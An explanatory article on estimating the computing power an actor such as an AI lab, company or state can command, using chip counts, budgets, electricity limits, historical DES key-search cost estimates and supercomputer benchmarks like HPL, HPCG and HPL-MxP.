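# Estimating the maximum computing power available to an actor at a given time

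## What "maximum available computing power" means

An actor's maximum available computing power is the highest rate of calculation that the actor, which may be a company, laboratory, state, agency or group, could use at a given date. Few actors publish this figure, so outsiders estimate it from things that are harder to hide, such as spending, chip sales, electricity supply and benchmark results. These estimates are needed by cipher designers, AI forecasters, and officials who write or check rules that apply above a certain amount of computing.

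At the end of 2025, Google owned chips equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. (The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and analysts now use it as a unit, the H100-equivalent or H100e.) Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a median estimate of about 1.58 million H100e for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, at the same date. The figures differ because Google had not yet installed all the chips it had bought, and DeepMind had access to a little under half of those that were running. The other running chips served outside customers of Google's cloud business and internal work such as choosing advertisements.

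| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median (million H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips Google owned | 4.98 | 4.25–5.85 |
| Chips Google had running | 3.42 | 2.62–4.55 |
| Chips DeepMind used | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |

Which row is the "maximum" depends on the question. For the work DeepMind was doing that December, it is the last row. If Google were willing to turn away cloud customers and switch off its own products for one project, it is the middle row. The question can't be answered until the estimator specifies who the actor is, what counts as available, the date, and which kind of operation to count.

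### The actor and its reach

It is hard to decide which computing power counts as an actor's. Epoch AI is unsure how much of DeepMind's computing supports Google's ordinary business, so even the scope of the 1.58 million figure is uncertain. Countries are harder still. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, "China" means companies based in mainland China. The category excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad, and it does not imply that the Chinese government owns any of the chips counted.

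The number of chips an actor owns is also a poor measure of how much computing power it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users of AI chips, own very little hardware and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a count of owned chips would put both near zero. Epoch AI assigns a rented chip to the cloud company in its list of owners and to the laboratory in its list of users, so adding figures from the two lists may count some chips twice.

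A delivered chip can't compute anything until someone installs it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of these were running by then, or about 12 million if it takes six.

The estimate also depends on whether it includes hardware the actor does not control. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines to serve its own customers, and OpenAI probably could not move those machines to research if it wanted to. Counting them could raise OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter. Whether to count them depends on whether the estimator wants to measure the hardware that runs OpenAI's models or the hardware OpenAI can direct.

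An actor can also acquire capacity quickly, so the computing power it could obtain by June can be much greater than what it was using in December. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that belonged to its competitor xAI and held about 300,000 H100e. That was about a quarter of the capacity Anthropic had been using at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI put at 1.19 million H100e in its median estimate. An analyst who looked only at Anthropic's existing fleet in December would have missed this additional capacity.

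An actor can usually apply far less computing power to a single job than its whole fleet provides. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model, released in 2024, on 16,000 H100s. Late that year it built a cluster of 100,000, about 15% of its AI computing at the time. Much of a fleet is busy with other work. In 2025, for example, OpenAI split its capacity about evenly between research and serving its users. There is also a technical limit. Derek Jones, who asked in 2022 how much computing might become available for training AI models, pointed out that hardware fails during very large calculations, and that the effort of recovering caps how much computing power one program can use.

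The date matters because computing power grows so fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold rise in two years. A fleet that quadruples each year grows by about 12% a month, so an estimate dated only "2025" could be off by a factor of four even if the count was correct.

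### Counting operations

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers that need not be whole, such as multiplying 2.5 by 0.3. Counting FLOPs requires a convention for how much each kind of operation counts. Netlib's *Terms*, a 1997 slide by the computer scientist Jack Dongarra, counts an addition or multiplication as one operation, a division or square root as four, and a logarithm as eight. The convention matters little for AI, since nearly all the work consists of multiplications and additions.

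Computing power is a rate, and its unit is FLOP/s, operations per second. A job has a size, and its unit is FLOP. Writers often use "FLOPS" for the rate and "FLOPs" for the size, which invites confusion; *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends the spelling that its title gives. The two quantities are related by

total operations = rate × time.

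OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 took 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days to train. One petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the total was 3,640 × 10^15 × 86,400, or about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepMind's 1.58 million H100e have a combined rate on paper of about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Dividing GPT-3's total by this rate converts it to 100 seconds. Actually training GPT-3 would take longer, because programs reach only part of the paper rate (the fraction is called utilisation) and such a job would not spread over so many chips.

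The paper rate is the theoretical peak: what the chip would do if every circuit were busy at every tick of its clock. Lockwood, in *peak FLOPS*, derives it for the H100. The chip has 528 tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply blocks of numbers. Each performs 1,024 operations per tick on 16-bit numbers, and the clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second:

528 × 1,024 × 1.83 × 10^9 ≈ 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

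The "16-bit" in that calculation is the precision, the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. With fewer digits, the numbers are less exact but the chip works faster. The same H100 has a peak of 67 trillion operations per second at 64 bits, 989 trillion at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. Simulations of weather or nuclear explosions have traditionally used 64 bits, while AI can use far fewer. NVIDIA's own specification lists 1,979 trillion for 16 bits and 3,958 trillion for 8 bits, double the figures above, because it assumes that two of every four values are zero and that the chip can skip them ("sparsity"). An estimate that uses the doubled figure for one chip and the plain, or "dense", figure for another overstates the first chip relative to the second by a factor of two.

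The ratio between a machine's speeds at different precisions varies with the hardware. For the GB300 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 chips newer than the H100, NVIDIA lists 720 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits and only 0.1 at 64 bits. Its 8-bit rate is several thousand times its 64-bit rate, compared with about thirty times for the H100. "8-bit" is also ambiguous for this machine, because its listed rate for 8-bit whole numbers is a thirtieth of its rate for 8-bit floating-point numbers.

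Large public claims about computing power can mislead when they omit the numerical precision and the machines counted. Eadline (2023), in *ExaFLOPS; You Keep Using That Word*, discusses a press report that China had 197 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is 10^18 operations per second). The entire TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest supercomputers whose owners submit a benchmark result, then totaled 5.24 exaFLOP/s. China would have needed about 18,000 machines of the list's average speed. But the TOP500 ranks machines at 64-bit precision, and the sentence in the press report gave neither a precision nor a description of the machines included. Without that information, the two totals cannot be compared, and the ratio between them is not evidence of a hidden stock of supercomputers.

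The H100e fixes the precision. For a fleet of one type of chip,

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit rate of the chip ÷ 1,979 trillion per second),

with dense rates throughout, and a mixed fleet is the sum over its types. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, is worth 0.66. The choice of 8 bits reflects current practice, since on the understanding given in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* the major laboratories now use such numbers widely, both to train models and to run them. The unit remains a comparison of specifications on paper. Two fleets of a million H100e can differ a good deal in useful work, and Epoch AI gives this warning about Huawei's chips in particular.

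### Bounds, and the constraints behind them

Three estimates of an actor's computing power are nearly always more useful than one. The lower bound is a value that the true figure cannot fall below if the evidence for it is sound. For xAI at the end of 2025, this was about 550,000 H100e, the estimated computing power of its two large sites in Memphis. The best estimate is the most probable value, given with a range. Epoch AI's best estimate for xAI was 615,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 551,000 to 700,000. It was higher than the lower bound because xAI reportedly had some smaller sites as well.

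An upper bound is a value that the true figure cannot exceed if a stated constraint holds. It is easy to confuse with the top of a range. Epoch AI's range for DeepMind ends at 2.55 million H100e, but this is a 90% range, with a one-in-twenty chance under its model that the true figure is higher. An upper bound for DeepMind would be everything Google owned, about 5 million H100e, or 5.85 million to allow for error in that count. The constraint is that DeepMind runs only on chips Google owns. If Google were renting capacity for DeepMind elsewhere, the bound would fail, and an estimator who had named the constraint would know to check for this.

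Money is the most familiar constraint, because an actor cannot buy or rent more computing power than it can pay for. It matters less for a state that can requisition machines, or a laboratory whose computing provider accepts shares instead of cash. The number of chips in existence limits every actor. No actor at the end of 2025 could have had more AI computing power than the roughly 20 million H100e that the industry had sold. This ceiling needs a margin of error, because the uncertainty ranges on Epoch AI's estimates for particular chips typically extend about 1.5 times in either direction from the median, and its total covers five large designers and excludes unsold stock.

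Electricity gives a third ceiling, whose height depends on what the actor may do. In a forecast for 2030, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a single campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts would support a training job of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. A network of sites across the United States, with 2 to 45 gigawatts and good enough connections between them, would support up to 2 × 10^30. An actor that paid for new power stations three to five years ahead could go further still. All of these are limits from electricity, and a writer who quotes one of them without its condition has left out most of the information. Where several constraints hold at once, the lowest ceiling is the one that counts:

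maximum ≤ the smallest of (limit from money, limit from chips, limit from electricity).

How tight a bound has to be depends on its use. A cipher designer wants to be sure that no attacker can try every key, and can often greatly overestimate the attacker's computing power without affecting the design. Suppose an attacker had all 5 million of Google's H100e and could test one key with each 8-bit operation, though a real test takes many operations. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and testing them all would take about a billion years. A hundredfold error in the attacker's computing power would not change the designer's decision. For an 80-bit key, the same calculation gives two minutes, so the details matter, above all how many operations one test needs.

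A generous upper bound is less useful to AI forecasters, because an error in either direction shifts the dates they predict. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, for example, projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to the equivalent of 100 million H100 GPUs. Forecasters need a best estimate and a range that reflects their uncertainty.

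Computing power appeals to rule-makers because it is easier to measure than an AI system's abilities. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) suggests that governments use public information about quantities of computing to estimate what various actors' AI can do, now and later. Legal thresholds, however, may be totals rather than rates. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A thousand H100s at their 8-bit peak would perform that many operations in about 58 days, and at 16 bits in twice the time; DeepMind's whole fleet would on paper need less than an hour. An inspector therefore has to multiply an upper bound on the actor's rate by the length of the period. If the product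 is below 10^25, the actor cannot have trained such a model in that time, provided the constraint behind the bound held. If it is above, the inspector knows only that the actor had the means to train one.

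## From a budget to a quantity of computing

To work out the limit that money sets, an estimator needs the price of chips. For an actor that buys its hardware, the estimate is

computing power = budget × share spent on chips ÷ price per chip × performance per chip.

Suppose a company has $1 billion and spends half of it on H100s at $25,000 each. It gets 20,000 chips, with a combined 8-bit peak of about 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The other half pays for the equipment and buildings the chips need.

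The formula for an actor that rents is shorter, because the rent already covers those other costs:

H100e = budget ÷ (rent per H100e-hour × number of hours).

A year has 8,760 hours. At $2 an hour, one H100e costs $17,520 for the year, and $1 billion rents about 57,000 of them.

The renter gets almost three times as many chips as the buyer but has to give them back after a year. If the buyer's chips last three years, their full cost of $50,000 each works out at $1.90 an hour, before electricity and staff, so the two calculations roughly agree. The same comparison can check any pair of purchase and rental prices. If rents are far above the hourly cost of owning, either one of the prices is wrong or chips are so scarce that owners can charge extra.

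A renter's budget also determines the total number of operations rather than the rate. At $2 an hour, $1 billion pays for 500 million H100e-hours, or about 3.6 × 10^27 operations at the chips' theoretical peak speed. The renter could use those hours over a year on 57,000 H100e, or in a month on 685,000 if a supplier had enough chips. An estimate of rented computing power therefore has to state how long the rental lasts.

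The prices in these examples are round numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and they are not market quotations. An estimate for late 2026 needs prices that sellers were quoting then. Both results are inversely proportional to price, so they are easy to correct:

| Assumed price | Purchase price per H100e | H100e bought with $1 billion (half on chips) | Rent per H100e-hour | H100e rented for a year with $1 billion |
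|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $15,000 | 33,000 | $1 | 114,000 |
| Middle | $25,000 | 20,000 | $2 | 57,000 |
| High | $35,000 | 14,000 | $3 | 38,000 |

The price has to be per H100e, not per chip. Amazon's Trainium2 is equivalent to 0.66 H100e, so if it rented for $1 an hour, an H100e-hour would cost about $1.50. Price-performance, the computing power a dollar buys, also depends on precision. A $25,000 H100 provides about 79 billion operations per second per dollar at 8 bits, but only 2.7 billion at 64 bits.

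### What the price of a chip leaves out

To run, a chip needs a server with ordinary processors and memory, a network connecting it to other chips, and a building with power and cooling systems, as well as electricity and staff. Published price-performance figures usually omit most of these costs. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that electricity can be left out because the purchase price is most of the cost, but warns that cooling, installation and administration together might change this conclusion. It suggests estimating the full cost from cloud rental prices, minus the provider's profit.

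A rough calculation supports the point about electricity. If an H100, with its share of the server, network and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill is about $980 a year. Over three years, that adds up to about 12% of the price of a $25,000 chip.

The share spent on chips depends on what the budget covers. An order for servers includes no land or buildings, while a company's total capital spending may include data centres that it will fill with chips years later. Dividing that total by the price of a chip gives far too many chips. The analyst needs a realistic share for a best estimate, but for an upper bound it is safer to assume that all the money goes on chips, at the lowest price the actor could plausibly pay. At $25,000 a chip, assuming this raises the example from 20,000 H100s to 40,000.

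When an actor doesn't publish a budget, the estimator has to assume one. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra compared the most that one actor might spend on training a single AI system with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which she put at around 0.5% of US GDP for four years. She allowed up to 1% of the largest country's GDP for up to five years. In a $30 trillion economy, 1% is $300 billion a year, which at $2 an hour would rent 17 million H100e all year. That is nearly as many as the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025, so the supply of chips would probably limit such an actor more than its budget would.

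### Sorting attackers by budget

Cryptographers were making this kind of estimate long before AI forecasters did. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, and an attacker who knows no shortcut has to try one key after another ("brute force"). Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys. To choose a key length, the designer needs to know how many keys per second an attacker could try with the hardware they can afford.

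*Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) worked this out for six kinds of attacker. The poorest could only use spare time on other people's computers. Attackers with a few hundred dollars or more could buy FPGAs, chips that the buyer can reconfigure for a particular task. A $200 FPGA tested 30 million keys per second, which the study described as 1,000 times faster than a PC at about a tenth of the cost. Richer attackers could order ASICs, chips designed for a single task. ASICs were expensive to design, but a $10 chip could test 200 million keys per second.

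The table gives the average time each attacker would need to find a 40-bit key, the usual limit for software that US companies exported, or a 56-bit key, the length used by the US Data Encryption Standard (DES). The last column gives the key length needed for protection in late 1995, according to the study.

| Attacker | Budget | Hardware | 40-bit key | 56-bit key | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
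| Hacker | Tiny | Spare computer time | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 |
| Hacker | $400 | FPGA | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 |
| Small business | $10,000 | FPGA | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | FPGA | 24 seconds | 19 days | 60 |
| | | ASIC | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | |
| Big company | $10 million | FPGA | 0.7 seconds | 13 hours | 70 |
| | | ASIC | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | |
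| Intelligence agency | $300 million | ASIC | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 |

The purchase formula reproduces these times if about half the money goes on bare chips. With $300,000, the corporate department would then spend $150,000 on 15,000 ASICs, which together test 3 × 10^12 keys per second. A 56-bit key has about 7.2 × 10^16 possible values, and an attacker tries half of them on average. That takes 12,000 seconds, a little over three hours. The study gives the extra cost explicitly for FPGAs, whose $200 chip cost about $400 once mounted on a card.

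A larger budget lets an attacker find a key sooner but doesn't make each key cheaper. If the hardware runs constantly for three years, finding a 56-bit key costs $38 with ASICs, whether the attacker has spent $300,000 or $300 million. The type of chip matters more, since finding the same key with FPGAs costs about $5,000.

Blaze and colleagues based their 75-bit minimum on the richest attacker, an intelligence agency that could recover a 56-bit key in 12 seconds. The 19 extra bits multiply the number of possible keys by about 524,000, which raises the agency's time to roughly 70 days. It could then recover only five keys a year, at about $19 million each. To keep messages secret for 20 years, Blaze and colleagues recommended at least 90 bits. They assumed that the computing power available for a given cost would double every 18 months, which adds about 14 bits over that period. Both lengths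 are minimums because they are sufficient only if the attacker knows no method faster than trying every key, and Blaze and colleagues said cryptographers regarded that assumption as rash.

How rich an attacker to plan for is a matter of judgement, and it changes the answer a good deal. Lenstra, in *Key Lengths*, measured the cost of an attack in dollar-days, the price of the equipment multiplied by the number of days it needs. He took the protection that DES gave in 1982, about 40 million dollar-days, as adequate for commercial use. With the same 18-month doubling, the necessary key length in a given year is

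bits = 56 + 2 × (year − 1982) ÷ 3.

This gives 79 bits for 2016, the end of the 20-year period in the 1996 study, instead of that study's 90. Most of the difference comes from assuming different attackers. An agency that runs a $300 million machine for 70 days uses 21 billion dollar-days, about 500 times Lenstra's standard, which adds nine bits.

### Twenty years of estimates for DES

DES is a good test of the method, because cryptographers published estimates of the cost of breaking it for two decades before anyone publicly demonstrated a machine that could. Whitfield Diffie thought the key was too short as soon as he saw the proposed standard in 1975. In his foreword to *Cracking DES* (1998), he recalled first estimating that a machine that could break DES in a week would cost $650 million. He and Martin Hellman then worked on the problem together and lowered the estimate to $20 million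 for a machine that would take a day, which they published in 1977.

Diffie had already presented the design to about 20 experts from industry, universities and government in August 1976, according to the National Bureau of Standards' *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (1976). The Bureau was proposing the cipher as a standard. The machine would have a million chips at about $10 each, and each chip would test one key per microsecond. It could try every key in 20 hours and would find the right one in 10 hours on average. Diffie and Hellman put the cost of finding each key at about $5,000, and expected it to fall to perhaps $50 within ten years.

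The experts doubted that anyone could buy such chips. Existing technology took 40 microseconds per key, and manufacturers could not yet combine high speed, low power and low cost in one chip, although they could achieve each separately. The workshop's own version of the million-chip machine would cost $72 million: $50 million for chips at $50 each, $20 million for circuit boards and $2 million for system development. It would need 12 megawatts including cooling, compared with the 0.4 megawatts Diffie had allowed for his. The experts expected work on it to end in 1990, with a 10–20% chance of success. At another National Bureau of Standards workshop, one participant estimated that a machine that found one key a day would cost $200 million, and said nobody would ever build it.

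The cost estimates for roughly the same performance therefore differed by a factor of ten. That is a large error for someone planning to build the machine, but it mattered less to someone choosing a cipher, because a large state could afford even the highest figure. There were separate doubts about whether the machine would work at all.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, showed that a DES-cracking machine was feasible by building one in 1998. It had 1,536 custom chips, each testing 60 million keys per second, for a total design speed of 92 billion keys per second. At that speed it would find a key in 4.5 days on average. In its first public contest, in July 1998, it found the key in 56 hours, after searching 24.8% of the possibilities. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) gives a budget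 of about $210,000, with $80,000 for design, integration and testing and $130,000 for materials. Lenstra later gave the cost as $130,000 including design, but by EFF's account that sum covered only materials. Neither figure includes the control software, which volunteers wrote.

Dollar-days make it possible to compare machines of very different sizes:

| Year | Machine | Cost | Average time per key | Million dollar-days |
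|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Diffie and Hellman's design | $20 million | 10 hours | 8.3 |
| 1976 | The workshop's million-chip design | $72 million | 10 hours | 30 |
| 1980 | Estimate in Lenstra | $50 million | 2 days | 100 |
| 1993 | Michael Wiener's design | $1 million | 3.5 hours | 0.15 |
| 1996 | ASIC estimate in Blaze and colleagues | $300,000 | 3 hours | 0.04 |
| 1998 | EFF's machine | $210,000 | 4.5 days | 0.95 |

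Only the last of these machines was built, and it did worse for its price than the two most recent paper designs. It needed about 25 times as many dollar-days as the 1996 estimate. EFF's chips tested 60 million keys per second instead of the estimate's 200 million, and the whole project cost about $137 per chip, against the $20 or so that the 1996 figures imply. The small order was part of the reason. EFF's *Overview*, the first chapter of its book on the machine, says that more spending on design would have made the chips cheaper or faster. A built machine therefore gives a lower bound on what its budget can buy, and a good paper design may be closer to the upper bound.

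Judged by EFF's machine, Diffie and Hellman were right that the cost of finding a key would fall dramatically but too optimistic about how soon. Their figure of $5,000 per key assumes that their machine runs for about four and a half years. EFF's machine would find about 370 keys in that time, at roughly $570 each. This is much cheaper than $5,000 but still more than ten times the $50 they had expected by about 1986. *The Current State of DES*, a 1998 article in Dr. Dobb's Journal, was therefore too generous in saying that earlier predictions of the falling cost of such a machine had "turned out to be dead-on".

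US officials made a much larger error in the opposite direction. In 1997 the director of the FBI, Louis Freeh, asked at a congressional hearing how long it would take to break one message with a $3 million Cray supercomputer. William Crowell, deputy director of the National Security Agency, answered, "64 bits, 7,000 years." He had earlier given the same figure for a group of volunteers whose 78,000 computers had just broken a 56-bit message in 96 days. Eight more bits multiply the work by 256, so the volunteers would have needed 67 years, not 7,000. Copies of EFF's machine worth $3 million would have found a 64-bit key in about 80 days on average, if testing each key took no more work than for DES.

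### Checking a world total against its price

The same formula can be used in reverse to find what a claimed amount of computing would have cost. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, did this in *Global computing capacity* (2016) to reject a 2014 estimate by Vipul Naik. Naik had estimated that all the world's computers, running at full capacity, could together perform 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s. He based this on Hilbert and López's inventory of the world's hardware, which ended in 2007.

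The cheapest hardware that AI Impacts knew of, graphics chips, cost about $3 for each billion operations per second, or $1 a year if the hardware lasts three years. Naik's lower figure of 10^22 FLOP/s is 10 trillion times a billion operations per second, so it would have cost $10 trillion a year, about 13% of the world's output of about $80 trillion at the time. Naik's higher figure would have taken about 1,300%, which is impossible, and AI Impacts considered even 13% implausible.

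AI Impacts then used spending to make its own estimate. The world had spent roughly $300 billion to $1,500 billion on hardware in 2015. At $3 per billion operations per second, this buys 10^20 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Multiplying by three, to include purchases from the previous two years, gives 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. AI Impacts thought this was probably too high, because spending had been growing and many buyers did not choose the cheapest hardware. It therefore lowered the bottom of the range to 7.5 × 10^19. But Hilbert and López had counted about 2 × 10^20 instructions per second for 2007, and the world was unlikely to have less computing power eight years later, so AI Impacts settled on 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

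The rejection of Naik's upper figure is convincing, because the price used would have to be more than ten times too high for the world to have afforded that much computing. The replacement estimate is much less convincing. Its spending figures differ by a factor of five, partly because the market forecasts AI Impacts consulted differed on what counts as hardware. It also implies that the world's computing power grew by at most 25% a year after 2007, whereas Hilbert and López found growth of 61% a year for general-purpose computers and 86% for specialised ones between 1986 and 2007. AI Impacts called the slowdown surprising and could not explain it.

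Using a single price for all hardware is probably a weakness. In the 2007 inventory, specialised chips accounted for 32 times as much computing as general-purpose computers, and the price of a graphics card may be a poor guide to the cost of operations on those chips. AI Impacts has since added a warning that the page is out of date and may have been inaccurate even for 2015.

### When the price is wrong for the actor

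An upper bound based on a budget holds only if the actor cannot get computing power more cheaply than the estimator assumes. Special-purpose chips are the most important reason such a bound can fail. The experts at the 1976 workshop considered adapting a STAR or Cray supercomputer to search for DES keys, and estimated that a modified STAR would cost $9–11 million and take 23 to 91 years to try every key. The million-chip machine would cost about seven times as much and take 20 hours, making it more than a thousand times faster per dollar.

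Actual attacks on DES show a similar advantage. In 1998 Robert Litt, a Justice Department official, told the Senate that breaking one DES message had taken 14,000 Pentium-level computers over four months. That search covered about a quarter of the keys, so each computer tested roughly 120,000 keys per second. Twenty-nine of EFF's chips would have done the same work in the same time. EFF explained that DES is slow in software but fast in hardware, and that a chip with a single task can hold many copies of a small circuit instead of the parts needed to run many different programs.

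The size of the advantage depends on how fixed the calculation is. Bitcoin mining repeats one function, and *Transformative AI and Compute* describes mining chips as orders of magnitude more efficient than general-purpose hardware. AI developers keep changing their methods, so a chip that could run only one design might soon be useless. The chips they use are also already partly specialised, so further specialisation would gain less over them than it did over a Pentium. An estimator should therefore consider what the actor wants to compute before choosing a price, and should not start from the price of an H100 if the target is a widely used cipher.

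A company that designs its own chips also pays less than the market price, because it doesn't pay another chip designer's profit. If Google could make an H100e for $10,000 when others paid $25,000, $500 million would get it 50,000 of them instead of 20,000. An upper bound for such a company has to use the cost of production. Some actors pay nothing for computing. Blaze and colleagues reported that two French students broke a 40-bit key using idle time on the École Polytechnique's computers.

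Small special-purpose machines are also hard to detect. Fewer than ten people, none full-time, built EFF's machine in about 18 months, including the early research. As Diffie recalled, Wiener remarked in his 1993 paper that the money for his design could be hidden in one director's budget at the telecommunications laboratory where he worked. A larger project would leave more traces, such as orders with chip manufacturers and the recruitment of chip designers.

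Prices can also lead to an overestimate of computing power, because a very large buyer may be unable to get the usual price. Participants at the 1976 workshop gave two different accounts of what a million chips would cost. One group of experts estimated that a chip would cost $100 at low volumes but only $10 if a standard product were made at a rate of a million a year for four years. Mr. Hillis of Motorola said that a single order for a million key-searching chips would probably cost closer to $100 each than $10, and that a customer placing such a large order would want a second supplier, which could double the cost. Diffie and Hellman had budgeted for a mass-market price, although nobody else would buy the chip their machine needed.

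AI chips have a mass market, but a single buyer can now be large enough to affect it. At $2 an hour, $100 billion would rent 5.7 million H100e for a year, more than a quarter of all those sold by the end of 2025. Other customers were already using many of them, so the new renter would have to outbid those customers or wait for manufacturers to make more. If the rent rose to $4 an hour, the same money would rent half as many. The estimate of 5.7 million would still be a valid upper bound, but it would be too high as a best estimate.

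## From theoretical peak to useful work: what benchmarks show

Dividing a budget by the price of a chip gives the number of chips, and the chips' specifications give a theoretical peak. Real programs run slower than this, and how much slower depends on what they compute. LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen that entered the TOP500 list in first place in June 2026, has a theoretical peak of 2.736 exaFLOP/s at 64 bits. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), the machine reached 2.198 exaFLOP/s on a benchmark called HPL, 7.92 on HPL-MxP and 0.022 on HPCG. The highest score is 360 times the lowest. Before using any of them, an estimator has to know what each benchmark computes and which is closest to the actor's work.

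### What HPL, HPCG and HPL-MxP compute

HPL (High Performance Linpack) is the benchmark that determines a machine's place on the TOP500. It solves a very large set of simultaneous linear equations using 64-bit numbers. The coefficients form a matrix, a table with n rows and n columns, and the program splits this matrix into two triangular ones from which it can easily work out the solution. The score is a standard count of operations divided by the time taken:

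score = (2/3 × n³ + 3/2 × n²) ÷ time.

LineShine's published details are enough to check its score. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives n as 37,647,359, and Lockwood gives the time as 16,181 seconds, about four and a half hours. The formula gives 3.56 × 10^22 operations, or 2.198 × 10^18 per second, which matches the official result. At eight bytes per number, the matrix would have filled about 11.3 petabytes of the machine's roughly 13 petabytes of memory.

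HPL scores are high because the benchmark does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory. HPCG Benchmark's *HPCG, HPL, STREAMS* explains that doubling the number of equations HPL solves multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the memory traffic by only four. On a large enough problem, the arithmetic circuits therefore spend little time waiting for data, which is how LineShine reached 80% of its theoretical peak. Few scientific programs do this much arithmetic per number fetched, so HPL overestimates how fast most of them will run.

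According to the *HPCG Specification*, HPCG (High Performance Conjugate Gradients) also solves linear equations, but ones like those for heat spreading through a solid object. Each point in the object affects only its neighbours, so nearly all the matrix entries are zero and the program stores only the rest. As the problem gets larger, arithmetic and memory traffic in HPCG grow at the same rate. The processor does little with each entry before it needs another, so the score depends mostly on how fast the memory can supply data.

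A rough calculation shows why LineShine's HPCG score is so low. Each node, a server with two processors, can read about 8 terabytes per second from its fastest memory. If each stored entry takes 12 bytes (eight for its value and four for its position) and needs one multiplication and one addition, a node can perform about 1.3 trillion operations per second, or 1.1% of its 64-bit peak of 120.6 trillion. At that rate, the 22,680 nodes in the HPL run would reach about 30 petaFLOP/s, compared with the measured score of 22 petaFLOP/s.

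HPL-MxP (short for "mixed precision") solves equations to the same 64-bit accuracy as HPL but does most of the arithmetic with shorter numbers. It first factors the matrix at low precision to get an approximate solution, then improves that solution in a series of 64-bit steps. Under HPL-AI's *Rules*, a run is invalid if it needs more than 50 steps or if the final error is too large.

The HPL-MxP score uses the same operation count as HPL, even though the machine performs most of the operations at lower precision. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025), in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, therefore caution that the result is not in traditional FLOP/s. LineShine's 7.92 exaFLOP/s means that it finished as quickly as a 64-bit machine sustaining that rate on HPL would have. That rate is almost three times LineShine's own theoretical 64-bit peak.

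In *HPL-MxP*, Lockwood criticises the benchmark for rewarding low precision above everything else. Its matrices are easier to solve than HPL's, and on a large problem the low-precision stage takes nearly all the time. Going from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles the score without improving the answer. After some entrants began using 8-bit numbers around November 2025, the rules changed to require at least 16 bits. A current score therefore roughly measures 16-bit speed. LineShine's score was 72% of its 16-bit peak of about 10.9 exaFLOP/s.

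The next table compares LineShine with three US machines and Fugaku, a Japanese machine that uses no separate accelerator chips. All figures are in exaFLOP/s, and the theoretical peaks come from TOP500 (2026).

| Machine | 64-bit theoretical peak | HPL | HPCG | HPL-MxP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.736 | 2.198 | 0.0220 | 7.92 |
| El Capitan | 2.821 | 1.809 | 0.0174 | 16.7 |
| Frontier | 2.056 | 1.353 | 0.0141 | 11.4 |
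| Aurora | 1.980 | 1.012 | 0.0056 | 11.6 |
| Fugaku | 0.537 | 0.442 | 0.0160 | – |

LineShine leads on HPL and HPCG, but El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is more than twice as fast on HPL-MxP. El Capitan also has a slightly higher theoretical peak at 64 bits, but ranks second on HPL because it reached only 64% of that peak. TOP500 (2026) reported no changes in the HPL top ten in November 2026. Fugaku has a fifth of LineShine's HPL score but almost three-quarters of its HPCG score.

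The difference on HPL-MxP comes from the hardware. El Capitan has AMD accelerators, which are much faster at low precision, and its HPL-MxP score is 9.2 times its HPL score. The ratio is only 3.6 for LineShine, which uses only general-purpose processors, and 24.4 for CHIE-4, which Japan's SoftBank built from Nvidia's B200 AI chips. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that experts told Reuters LineShine's first place did not make it the world's fastest computer for AI, and the HPL-MxP results support that view.

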